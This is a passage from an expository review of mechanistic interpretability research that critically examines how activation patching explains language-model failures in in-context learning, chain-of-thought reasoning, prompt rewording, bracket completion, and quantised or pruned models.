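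Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar chain in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features (interpretable patterns in its activations) for Dallas, then for Texas, and combines the Texas features with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model gave the wrong answer the account predicted, "Sacramento". This example shows that a model can reason through an intermediate step, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

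### Rules learned from examples

Models can also pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) used two rules for sequences of three arbitrary tokens. In ABA the third token repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The prompt gave complete sequences followed by an incomplete one. With one example, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule only 17% of the time, although one example is enough to tell the two rules apart. With ten examples, it followed the rule 99% of the time.

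Earlier research had identified three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads convert the tokens into variables such as A and B, induction heads predict which variable comes next, and retrieval heads turn that variable back into a token. (These induction heads work on variables, unlike the ones in the indirect object circuit.) Wessel found that the leading heads were largely the same with one example as with ten, but their effects were up to eight times as strong with ten.

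To find out whether the weak circuit could still do the task, Wessel copied these heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. The table gives percent accuracy on the ABA rule.

| Heads patched, and donor | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| All three groups, matched donor | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Retrieval heads only, matched donor | 67.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
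| Induction heads only, matched donor | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Induction heads only, shuffled-token donor | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

Each kind of donor or control rules out a different explanation. A matched donor ends with the same example and the same incomplete sequence as the recipient, so a change of vocabulary can't explain the improvement. But because the donor also has the same correct answer, the patch might simply supply that token.

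The shuffled-token donor follows the same rule with entirely different tokens, so it can't supply the answer. In Llama, patching the induction heads worked as well with this donor as with the matched donor, which suggests that these heads carry the rule in abstract form. The shuffled-token donor gave 69% of the matched donor's improvement in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so the heads in those models seem to carry some information about the particular tokens too.

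The random-head control patches the same number of heads at the same positions, but uses heads from outside the circuit. It rules out that just any activations from a longer prompt would help. Accuracy fell in Gemma and rose by only a few points in the other two models.

These results don't rule out that the patch carries only a general signal that the prompt contains plenty of examples. Wessel tested this possibility with prompts that contained only the incomplete sequence. Given the same prompt, the model tended to output the sequence's first token when patched from an ABA donor and its second when patched from an ABB donor. Accuracy in Gemma rose from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 7.5% to 72.5% for ABB. This shows that the patch carries a specific rule, but it isn't the recovery of a lost answer, since a prompt without examples has no right answer until the donor supplies a rule.

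The evidence that the patches do more than supply the answer is weaker for the retrieval heads. Wessel argues that if the patches only supplied the answer, accuracy in Gemma should have reached 99% instead of 88%. But patching only some of the relevant heads could also explain the shortfall, and Wessel suggests elsewhere that the search probably missed some. In Llama and Qwen, patching the retrieval heads alone produced most of the improvement.

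Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads in Gemma over many ten-example prompts, summed them into one vector, and injected a scaled-up version into prompts without examples. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose to 86%. Switching off the retrieval heads cut accuracy to 13%, while switching off the induction heads cut it only to 65%. The vector can therefore partly replace the induction heads, but the model still depends on the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a token.

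With one-example prompts, the model seems to fail because only a weak signal reaches a working circuit. Someone who saw only the 17% accuracy might conclude that the model can't follow the rule. However, the task is little more than copying from the right column. Wessel found the same strengthening of the circuit on puzzles that change letters in a sequence, but did not repeat the patching between prompts on those puzzles.

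### Reasoning written out as text

Models now solve most hard problems by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Information can therefore travel both through activations, as in all the experiments above, and through the text itself.

Suppose a model writes "16 − 3 = 13" and then has to double the result. If a researcher damages the activations that represent 13 after the model has written the number, later attention heads can still read "13" from the text, so those activations will seem not to matter. If the researcher damages them before the model writes the number, the model may write 12 instead, which will change everything after it, and the measured effect will include all the later text. In both cases, a patch at one token covers only part of the process. Forcing the patched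 and unpatched runs to continue with the same text would isolate the effect that passes through activations alone.

Patching between two chains of thought is also difficult because they rarely have the same length or reach the same step at the same token position. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched without matching the texts. They took the residual stream at one token of a written solution, inserted it at the last token of a prompt that asked for the answer without steps, and let the model continue writing freely. On school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.6% with written reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, including many that the model got wrong in its written solution.

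That figure comes from a very large number of attempts. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested every token of the chain at about half the layers, so a chain of 150 tokens gives about 2,400 patches. A typical patch succeeded much less often, between 18% and 33% of the time depending on the layer. When they replaced the successful vectors with random ones of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer.

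They conclude that single vectors from the chain often contain enough information to solve the problem. This may overstate what the vectors contain. Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked more often than patches from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), even though most of the results come later. Patches from verbs worked much more often than patches from the numbers in the calculations (41.8% against 13.2%), and they more often led the model to write out its reasoning. Many patches may therefore have worked by making the model reason step by step again, so that the solution came from the text it wrote after the patch. Either way, the model could still solve the problem and had failed because of the instruction to skip the steps.

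Successful patches were rarer when the original written solution was wrong. A randomly chosen correct solution had an 82% chance of having a higher share of successful patches than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Incorrect solutions therefore seem to contain some useful states, but fewer than correct ones.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, patched attention heads instead, in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on simple word problems. They made both prompts lead to the phrase "The answer is" to get a matching position in each run. They took each head's output at each token of the written reasoning in turn and inserted it just after that phrase in the run without reasoning. They averaged the results by part of speech because the effects of single tokens were noisy.

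Dura and colleagues found that patching any single head made no meaningful difference, but patching the most influential heads for each part of speech together moved the output towards that of the run with reasoning. Random activations did not have this effect, but activations from a different problem partly did. Since another problem usually has a different answer, the heads must carry some more general information, such as the kind of answer to give. These patches all act at the point where the model gives its answer, so they show what the final step can use, but not how the model arrived at each line of its reasoning.

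Patching many tokens at once covers more of the process. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) did this for two models judging whether the author of a story was in the wrong. It compared responses to two versions of the prompt, matching tokens by their position in the response, and measured how far a patch moved one output distribution towards the other. Patching all the tokens in a chosen set moved it 2.3 to 8.1 times as far as patching the same number of random tokens. One set contained only filler (spaces and line breaks in Gemma-4-E4B-it, line breaks and punctuation in a version of DeepSeek-R1). A person reading the reasoning would learn nothing from these tokens, but their activations influenced what the models wrote.

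Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in a few hidden vectors, which they feed back into themselves, instead of in text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) patched such a model at every input token, at a marker that starts the reasoning, at each of six hidden steps, and at two positions where the model produces its answer. It also corrupted each input token separately to trace where that token's information went. The model writes nothing between the question and the answer, so intermediate results cannot bypass a patch through the text.

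## When a change to the prompt breaks the answer

A model that fails only when someone rewords a question still has the ability to answer it. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used activation patching to look for the source of such failures. They wrote a variant of each of 677 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, keeping the correct answer the same. They changed the characters' names in 341 variants and the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip whenever a model got the original right and the variant wrong.

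| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates count losses but not gains. If 30 of 100 answers change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right, the flip rate is 30% but accuracy falls by only 10 points.

Other evidence suggests that fragility varies a lot between models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 open-weight models on GSM-Symbolic, which gives GSM8K problems new names and quantities. Accuracy changed significantly in only eight models, and in four of those the larger numbers in the new problems could account for the change. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with written reasoning and found that the changes in GSM-Symbolic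 turned a right answer into a wrong one on 1.8% of problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) made harsher changes to competition problems, including distorting the text. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus.

### Three failure types from one patching test

Han and colleagues first used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-token predictions as if it were the final layer. In all three models, the predictions for the two prompts diverged about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in stable ones. The gap between them also grew at more of the later layers. This growth only weakly predicted failure. Even in Mistral, where it worked best, a randomly chosen flipped pair had only a 68% chance of scoring higher on this measure than a randomly chosen stable one.

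For the first 60 flipped cases in each model, they then patched activations from the original prompt into the reworded one, one layer at a time, at the token positions where the two runs diverged. Patching restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They also set the output of one attention or MLP layer to zero in the reworded run.

From these results they defined three types of failure. A failure is "localized" if patching recovers more than half the cases, as in Llama. If patching recovers fewer than a tenth, the failure is "distributed" when zeroing attention layers rescues more cases than zeroing MLP layers (27 against 21 in Mistral) and "entangled" when zeroing MLP layers rescues more (29 against 24 in Qwen).

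The small sample is a problem for this classification, though not the main one. With 60 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's recovery rate runs from about 59% to 82%, far above the other two rates. But 3 out of 60 and 0 out of 60 are too close to tell apart, and the distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" depends on margins of five or six cases.

Inferring a distributed failure from low recovery is less secure. Suppose two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ only in a name. If a researcher copies in the original vectors for the name before the first layer, the model in effect receives the original question, so it must give the right answer again. Patching the residual stream at every position in a later layer would also restore the answer, even if the failure were spread over forty heads.

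A recovery rate of zero suggests that the patches left out something important or put it in the wrong place. New names and number formats can shift token positions, and Han and colleagues do not report matching the lengths of their prompts. The three models also split text into tokens differently, which could partly explain why their results differ. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on the answer token and could have missed effects earlier in the reasoning.

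Patching one layer at only some positions also leaves in place any information from the changed words that has already reached the unpatched positions. The test can miss a partial recovery because it records only whether the final answer is right.

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) avoids two of these problems in a study of prefixes that change models' verdicts on syllogisms. It matches prompt tokens by content, leaves the added prefix unpatched, and measures how much each patch reduces the prefix's effect on the answer scores.

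### Patching between matched prompts

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied a different change to the prompt, the addition of an irrelevant clause that suggests using an extra number. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote out its reasoning, this clause lowered its accuracy from 95.0% to 78.0%. A neutral clause containing the same number lowered it only to 89.8%.

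The experiment used 346 pairs of neutral and distracting prompts, matched in length, in which the model got only the neutral version right. At each layer, the experiment copied the residual stream for the whole question from the neutral run into the distracted one, then let the model write its reasoning. The score was the log probability of the right answer rather than whether the model answered correctly. In the 80-layer model, recovery was 1.00 up to layer 22 and fell to 0.10 by layer 36.

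In another experiment, they patched between problems that differed by one arithmetic operation, and the effect faded over the same layers. They concluded that the model plans its operations in those layers and that the distractor corrupts the plan. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-9B and in Qwen-2.5-14B, a larger Qwen model than the one in which Han and colleagues recovered nothing. This isn't a direct replication, because the models and prompt changes differ, but it suggests that the lack of recovery came from the patching procedure rather than from a property of Qwen.

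Qu and Gomes identified 134 attention heads in layers 23 to 36 that, when they attend to the distracting clause, lower the score of the word that begins the model's first sentence about it. Doubling these heads' outputs corrected 51% of the failures. As a control, which Han and colleagues did not include, they doubled a similar number of random heads from other layers, and this corrected 19%. Doubling the heads that raise the word's score corrected 33%, although one might expect this to cause more failures. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the two selected groups corrected 26% and 24% of failures, barely more than the 21% for random heads.

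Rewordings can also change the position of every word. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged the phrases in Hindi and Malayalam versions of GSM8K questions, which both languages allow without changing the meaning. This lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the Hindi questions from 76.3% to 61.8% when the prompt included no worked examples. They then patched activations from the original questions into 65 failed Hindi cases and 67 failed Malayalam ones, one category of word at a time. Patches worked best between layers 5 and 25, and restoring phrases that link a thing to its quantity recovered the most answers. This fits their separate analysis of the model's errors in Hindi, where the most common error was attaching a quantity to the wrong thing. They too counted only fully correct answers, and they did not compare their patches with a random one, so it is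 unclear how many of these cases a small arbitrary change would also have fixed.

### Repairing the three models

Han and colleagues tested their classification by trying to repair the failures. One method, steering, added the average difference between activations on the original and reworded prompts to the model's activations. Another was to fine-tune a few layers chosen from the earlier tests. They expected localized failures to be the easiest to repair, and Llama did have the highest success rate.

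| Cases corrected | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching from the original prompt | 71.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Steering | 12.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Fine-tuning selected layers | 11.3% | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| Zeroing one attention or MLP layer, average over all layers | 16.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |

The last row is calculated from the average number of layers whose removal corrected each case. For Llama, zeroing one layer at a time corrected a case for an average of 5.78 of the 32 attention layers and 4.95 of the 32 MLP layers, or 10.73 successes in 64 attempts.

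Switching off a layer at random would therefore have corrected about as many failures as the targeted repairs did, with the models in the same order. This comparison is approximate because the zeroing test used 60 cases per model, while the repairs used nearly all the flipped cases. Llama's failures may have been closer to the border between a right and a wrong answer, which would explain why both patching and repair worked best on Llama without assuming that its failures have a precise location.

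The repair results also do little to support the classification, because each type contains only one model. If repair rates were unrelated to the types, Llama would still have a one in three chance of having the highest rate. Its lead over Mistral is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over Qwen could be (27 of 222 cases against 14 of 195, p ≈ 0.09).

Even in Llama, the best repair left nearly 88% of the failures uncorrected. A successful patch used activations from the original version of the same question, which carried information about its particular names and quantities. A repair has to work without those activations. Finding a layer where they restore the answer doesn't show how the model could compute them from the reworded question.

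### Errors without a broken component

A prompt can also make a model fail even when every component is working normally. Rai and colleagues found this in their study of closing brackets, which covered four GPT-2 models, Llama 2 7B, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b. A typical prompt ends with "print(str(str(819", which the model has to complete with three closing brackets. Each model's vocabulary has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to choose the right token.

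All seven models were almost perfect when the prompt needed one or two brackets. When it needed four, all the GPT-2 models scored 0% and Llama 2 scored 1%, while Pythia scored 83% and CodeLlama 87%. GPT-2 XL also scored 0% on prompts that needed three.

Rai and colleagues measured which of the four tokens each attention head and MLP neuron promoted. They called a component's mechanism sound if it promoted the correct token at least 70% of the time for more than one number of brackets. Only 4 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL met this standard. Most components were reliable for at most one number of brackets and added noise on the others. Many raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together. For example, one CodeLlama neuron raises the scores of both the three-bracket and four-bracket tokens when the correct answer is four.

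An invented example shows how this produces errors. Suppose two sound heads each add 1.5 points to the three-bracket token, and twenty less reliable components each add 0.2 points to the two-bracket token. When the prompt needs two brackets, the twenty components add enough to produce the right answer. When it needs three, they add the same amount, and the two-bracket token wrongly wins by 4 points to 3. Doubling the output of the two sound heads raises their total to 6 and corrects the answer, although neither head was faulty.

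When Rai and colleagues strengthened the ten most reliable heads in GPT-2 XL, its accuracy rose from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every version of the task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. The researchers could not explain this exception. In arithmetic, Pythia's multiplication improved the most, from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL's addition stayed at 0%.

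More than one set of heads could correct the answer. In Pythia, strengthening either of two sets of four heads, with no head in common, brought accuracy on four brackets to about 100%. Strengthening the heads that patching identified as important did not always help. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten reliable heads brought accuracy to about 100%, but also strengthening five heads that patching had found at earlier token positions reduced it to 4%. Patching could not be used where a model always failed, because there was no successful run to copy from or disrupt.

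This is good evidence that the models contained useful signals too weak to determine the answer. The evidence that faulty components caused the errors is less direct, because Rai and colleagues strengthened the sound components but did not remove the faulty ones. Strengthening a head that favours the right token will help regardless of why the model chose the wrong one. The test prompts also differed from those used to choose the heads only in the number, so the gains could be smaller on ordinary code.

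### When a patch removes the problem

The examples in a prompt can conflict. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models sums such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and asked them to work out what the question mark stood for and apply it to a new pair of numbers. They then changed one example to follow a different rule, such as multiplication. Across this task and one with invented words, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points, even though the correct examples were always the majority. On the arithmetic task, when the conflict changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the minority rule 81% of the time.

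Jiao and colleagues suggest that heads in early and middle layers pick up both rules, and that later heads then help settle which rule determines the answer. They argue that patching cannot isolate the later heads. Suppose an early head passes on "multiply" from the changed example, and a late head gives it too much weight. Replacing the early head's output with one from a prompt without the conflict restores the right answer, because the late head no longer receives "multiply". The patch shows that the early head matters, but not what it does. The early head looks as if it resolves conflicts, when the patch has only removed the conflict. Jiao and colleagues give this problem as a reason for choosing another method, but they did not test how often it happens.

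Their alternative was logit attribution, which calculates how much a head's output adds directly to the score of each possible answer. If $d_h$ is the amount that head $h$ adds to the right rule's score minus the amount it adds to the wrong rule's, the head's susceptibility is

$$s_h = d_h(\text{no conflict}) - d_h(\text{conflict})$$

A head that favours "plus" by 2 points without the conflict and by 0.5 with it has a susceptibility of 1.5. The most susceptible heads were mostly in late layers.

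This method measures the head while the conflict is present, but it ignores effects that pass through later components. That favours late heads, so the concentration of high-scoring heads in late layers may partly reflect the method. A high score also doesn't prove that a head resolves the conflict badly, since the head could be accurately passing on a bad signal from earlier in the model. Jiao and colleagues found that switching off the early heads reduced the susceptibility of some late ones, so these scores also depend on earlier parts of the model.

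They acknowledge that attribution doesn't establish causation, so they tested for it by switching off the most susceptible heads. Accuracy under conflict rose by up to 10.3% in relative terms in Qwen3-0.6B, but by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B. Switching off random heads lowered accuracy. The selected heads therefore contribute to the errors, though the gains from switching them off were usually small.

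The same objection applies to part of Qu and Gomes's argument. Recovery was complete when they patched at layer 22, so they concluded that the distractor had not corrupted the model's earlier processing. But their donor prompt contained no distractor, so the patch would have erased any mistake the first 22 layers had made about it. Their experiment with doubled heads is better evidence on this point because it left the distracting clause in place. A patching experiment could do the same by using a donor run in which the model reads a distracting clause and still answers correctly.

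## When compression breaks the model

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, usually 16-bit numbers, to the nearest value on a much coarser grid. The grid has up to 16 values at 4 bits and only 4 at 2 bits. Some methods also round the activations while the model runs. Pruning can remove single weights, neurons or whole attention heads.

Rounding harms small values most because the grid has to stretch to cover the largest one. Suppose a 4-bit grid has seven steps on either side of zero, and the largest activation in a vector is an outlier of 70. Each step is then 10, so every value between −5 and 5 becomes zero, while the outlier is preserved exactly.

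### Patching a 4-bit and a 2-bit model

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B after compressing it with GPTQ, a common method that rounds only the weights. The original model correctly completed 7,777 statements, such as ones naming a country's capital. The 4-bit version got 2,116 of these wrong, and the 2-bit version failed almost completely. For the 2,116 failures, Zhou and colleagues copied the residual stream from the original into each compressed version, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

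In the 4-bit model, patches at the last token of the subject in early layers restored much of the lost performance, but in the 2-bit model, patches at the subject did almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues call the 4-bit failure signal degradation, in which the components still work but pass along imprecise information. They call the 2-bit failure computation collapse, in which the components no longer work.

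The researchers also compared the compressed models' MLP layers with the original's at the last subject token. Each neuron in these layers has a gate that mostly opens or closes according to the sign of a number. In the 2-bit model, more than 30% of these signs had flipped, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The most active 1% of neurons in the two models had an overlap of about 0.1 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either group), which means two groups of 100 would share about 18. The layers' outputs pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity near 0. In the 4-bit model, the similarity was about 0.8 even on facts it got wrong.

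These measures come from models compressed throughout, so a gate in layer 20 may flip because its input is already wrong rather than because of its own weights. Zhou and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate these causes. In the first, they reduced only the earliest layers to 2 bits. On facts that the 4-bit model still recalled correctly, compressing the first layer alone cut accuracy from 100% to 65.5%, and compressing the first six cut it to 2.5%, although the other 26 layers were intact. In the second, they kept the early layers at 4 or 8 bits and compressed the rest to 2. Similarity to the original stayed above 0.9 until the first 2-bit layer and then collapsed. So 2-bit layers ruin a good signal wherever they are in the model, which is firmer evidence of broken components than the failed patches.

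### Why a failed patch is hard to interpret

A successful patch shows that the layers after it can still use a good vector, but a failed patch shows only that something else is still wrong. Suppose a researcher restores the vector for "Colosseum" after layer 10 of a 2-bit model. For the model to answer "Rome", a later head has to attend to that token and copy the right information from it, the last position has to represent the question correctly, and the final layers have to preserve the result. Recovery is zero whether one of these steps fails or all of them do, so the researcher cannot tell from a failed patch whether the model has one broken head or 22 broken layers.

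Zhou and colleagues also measured recovery by the probability of the right answer, which can hide a partial recovery when that probability starts near zero. The same problem affects their second test, in which they set activations to zero. The test produced a clear pattern in the 4-bit model and a diffuse one in the 2-bit model, and they took the diffuse pattern as a sign that the 2-bit model's processing had broken down. But the 2-bit model already gave the right answer a probability near zero, so setting activations to zero could not have lowered it much.

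### Repairing the 4-bit models

Zhou and colleagues repaired the 4-bit models in two steps. In the first step, they kept the most vulnerable weights at higher precision. In Llama and Mistral, these were the weights in the first two layers, where compression did most of the harm. In Qwen and Gemma, the harm built up evenly across the layers, so they protected the weights with the most extreme outliers. In the second step, they found the layer whose intermediate prediction was most confident and amplified that prediction by a factor of 2 to 9, depending on the model.

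| Model | Facts lost at 4 bits | Recovered by protecting weights | Recovered with amplification too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,116 | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 507 | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 497 | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 774 | 33.9% | 64.1% |

Similar protection did not rescue the 2-bit models, and neither did a more advanced method of compensating for rounding errors.

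The percentages cover only facts that the 4-bit models got wrong, so they leave out any correct answers that the repair broke. In Llama, losing 28% of the facts that had survived compression would cancel the gain. Some of the lost facts were also borderline, since Llama got 28.2% of the same 2,116 facts right without any repair when Zhou and colleagues compressed it to 4 bits with a different method, AWQ. Protecting two layers restored a much larger share than that, so Llama's early layers probably are a source of the damage.

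Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested more broadly whether patching finds the layers worth repairing. They rounded the weights of nine models to 4 bits and scored them on 22 tasks. Patching indicated that the models' predictions depended most on the first and last MLP layers. They therefore raised the first and last layers to 8 bits and measured how much of the gap between the 4-bit and 8-bit scores this closed. They also tried raising each layer separately, and tried giving every group of 128 weights throughout the model its own rounding grid. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed in the eight models where all three could be tested.

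| Model | First and last layers | Best single layer | Finer grids everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2 | 43.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9 | 39.7 | 76.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5 | 50.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 36.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.6 | 14.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.8 | 4.7 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.1 | 3.9 | 41.1 |

The finer grids cost about 0.15 extra bits per weight, while raising two layers out of 32 to 8 bits costs 0.25. The cheaper change worked better in every model. (The figures for the best single layer are somewhat flattering, because the same test both chose the layer and scored it.)

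A layer can be essential to a prediction but lose little from rounding, which would explain why the first and last layers were usually poor choices. Patching between the original and the compressed copy might have led to better choices, since it responds to differences between the two. Even then, *Weight Patching* cautions that information may take effect in a different place from the weights that produce it.

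On average, Hu and Ramachandran had to restore 49% of the layers to close 75% of the gap, even when they started with the most helpful ones. In the five models where they compared the two, restoring a pair of layers together gained 0.91 to 1.10 times the sum of their separate gains, which is close to what would happen if many small losses simply added up. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where restoring three layers closed the whole gap. Zhou and colleagues saw the harm build up evenly in the same model, but they used a gentler rounding method and tested only factual recall, so where the damage is concentrated seems to depend on more than the model.

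### Random noise as a control

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied models that round activations to 4 bits. As is now common, they rotated each vector before rounding to spread its outliers over all the coordinates, then rotated it back. One of their tests gave the model 16 pairs of random tokens and asked for the partner of one token. In their patching experiment, Qwen3-4B scored 52.4% on this retrieval test at full precision and 41.6% after rounding.

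To trace the loss, the researchers restored attention heads in the compressed models to their full-precision outputs. They chose the heads on one set of 500 prompts and measured recovery on another. Restoring the 30 most important heads, a small share of each model's total, recovered 59% to 74% of the lost log probability of the right answer.

The same heads might stand out under any disturbance because the task depends on them, so this result may not be specific to quantisation. To test this, Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same average size and restored the same number of heads. If restoring those heads also undoes the effect of the noise, their location reflects the task more than the rounding.

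| Model | Heads in model | Recovery from rounding, top 30 heads | Recovery from noise, top 30 heads | Top 12 heads that help alone | Paths between heads that help alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 71% | −8% | 0 | 0 of 122 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 74% | 96% | 1 | 0 of 126 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 59% | 55% | 2 | 0 of 130 |

In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, the noise caused damage through largely the same heads. The result for Qwen3-4B doesn't fit this pattern, although it is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from −51% to 20%). Restoring the top 100 heads in that model more than reversed the effect of the noise.

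For a fair comparison, the noise has to closely resemble the real error. On general-knowledge questions, rounding made Llama-3.2-3B lose 227 of the 777 answers it had got right, while noise of the same average power made it lose 506. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu kept the exact size of every rounding error and randomised only its sign, the model lost 242. The number of answers lost therefore depends on how the error is spread over the coordinates as well as on its overall size.

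The last two columns of the table come from restoring single heads and, by path patching, single paths from one head to a later one. No head-to-head path restored any of the lost retrieval, and some made it worse. Only direct paths from a few heads to the output helped. On a simpler task, copying a repeated sequence, 7 to 11 of the top 12 heads helped when restored alone, so the method can detect single heads when their effects are large enough.

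Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that the retrieval damage is collective. This could mean that the heads depend on one another, or that each contributes too little to measure. In Qwen3-4B, ten heads recovered 30% and thirty recovered 71%, which is between 2% and 3% per head in both cases. Small additive contributions would produce roughly this pattern, but the margins of error are too wide to tell which explanation is right.

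### Five attempts to repair or explain the loss

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tried four repairs and one explanation, and all five failed to meet the success criteria they had set in advance, even though the heads that carried the damage were known.

They first strengthened the 30 heads that attended most to the answer. In Qwen3-4B this raised the quantised model's accuracy from 42.0% to 54.1%, above the original model's 51.9%. But the same change raised the original model to 60.9%, so it made retrieval easier in general and left the quantised model nearly 7 points behind. The usual formula, which ignores the original model's gain, would give a recovery of 122% and make the repair look complete.

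Next, they kept the most important attention heads at 8 bits. Doing this for ten heads recovered 23% to 34% of the lost retrieval accuracy, but no version of this repair measurably improved the models' answers to ordinary questions.

A third idea, restoring the length that every vector loses when small values are rounded to zero, did not help. With the shortening removed, the remaining error caused between 83% and 137% as much damage as the full error.

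The fourth repair gave extra precision to the directions that most affected the model's predictions. It was tested by rounding the residual stream vector in one layer. At an average of 3 bits, models kept 0.7% of their accuracy on the copying task with this repair, against 0.1% with plain rounding. They kept 98% when the vector was rotated before rounding.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu found little support for the proposed explanation that a head fails when the noise in its attention scores exceeds the margin between the right token and its strongest competitor. They had decided in advance to reject this explanation if its pseudo-R², a measure of how well it predicted individual failures, was below 0.2, and it was 0.01. A version with nothing fitted to the data predicted failure on 1% of prompts, but the actual rate was 37%.

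This is the clearest case of researchers finding where damage passes through a model without learning why it causes failures. Studying the rounding error itself gave a more useful explanation. Without rotation, 93% to 98% of the values entering one matrix in each MLP layer rounded to zero. With full rotation, about 20% did, and these carried only 0.5% of the vector's energy. The remaining error behaved much like noise, since noise of the same size did 59% to 111% as much damage to retrieval in the four fully rotated models. The main problem after rotation therefore seems to be the size of the error.

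The repair that worked followed from this analysis. It targeted one MLP input in Qwen3-4B, which a map of attention heads would not have shown. The standard software could rotate this input only in separate blocks, which left outliers behind. Rotating it as a whole reduced the accuracy loss on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, from 11.2 points to 6.0.

### Missing heads and misdirected heads

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small, in which researchers had identified the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights or at random, and did not retrain the model. On 300 prompts like the one about Mary and John, the unpruned model ranked the right name above the wrong one 94.8% of the time.

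Removing half the heads by weight size took out the heads that normally write the answer, and accuracy fell to 45.7%, about what guessing would give. Removing 30% of the neurons by weight size left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%. This is well below chance, so the model systematically preferred the wrong name. The name mover heads were still copying names, but one of them now gave 65% of its attention to "John" and 5% to "Mary", and the group's direct contribution to the logit difference changed from +3.6 to −1.1.

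Further pruning appeared to improve the model. Accuracy rose to 33.7% with half the neurons removed and to 42.2% with 70% removed, because the model's preference for the wrong name weakened along with the rest of its behavior.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the missing neurons had supplied information about names and positions, and that the name movers attend to the wrong place without it. They did not test this by restoring the information. Their results suggest, more specifically, that losing the signal that normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name could be enough to send them to "John". The heads that supply this signal kept only 21% of their direct contribution to the answer, and their influence on the name movers had disappeared or slightly reversed.

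The paper is also inconsistent about which neurons were removed. According to the description of the method, they were the ones with the smallest weights, but the explanation of the results only works if they were the ones with the largest. If they were the smallest, the explanation needs revising, because removing them did far more harm than removing 30% at random (a logit difference of −2.5 against −0.9). Weight size might then be a poor guide to a neuron's importance.

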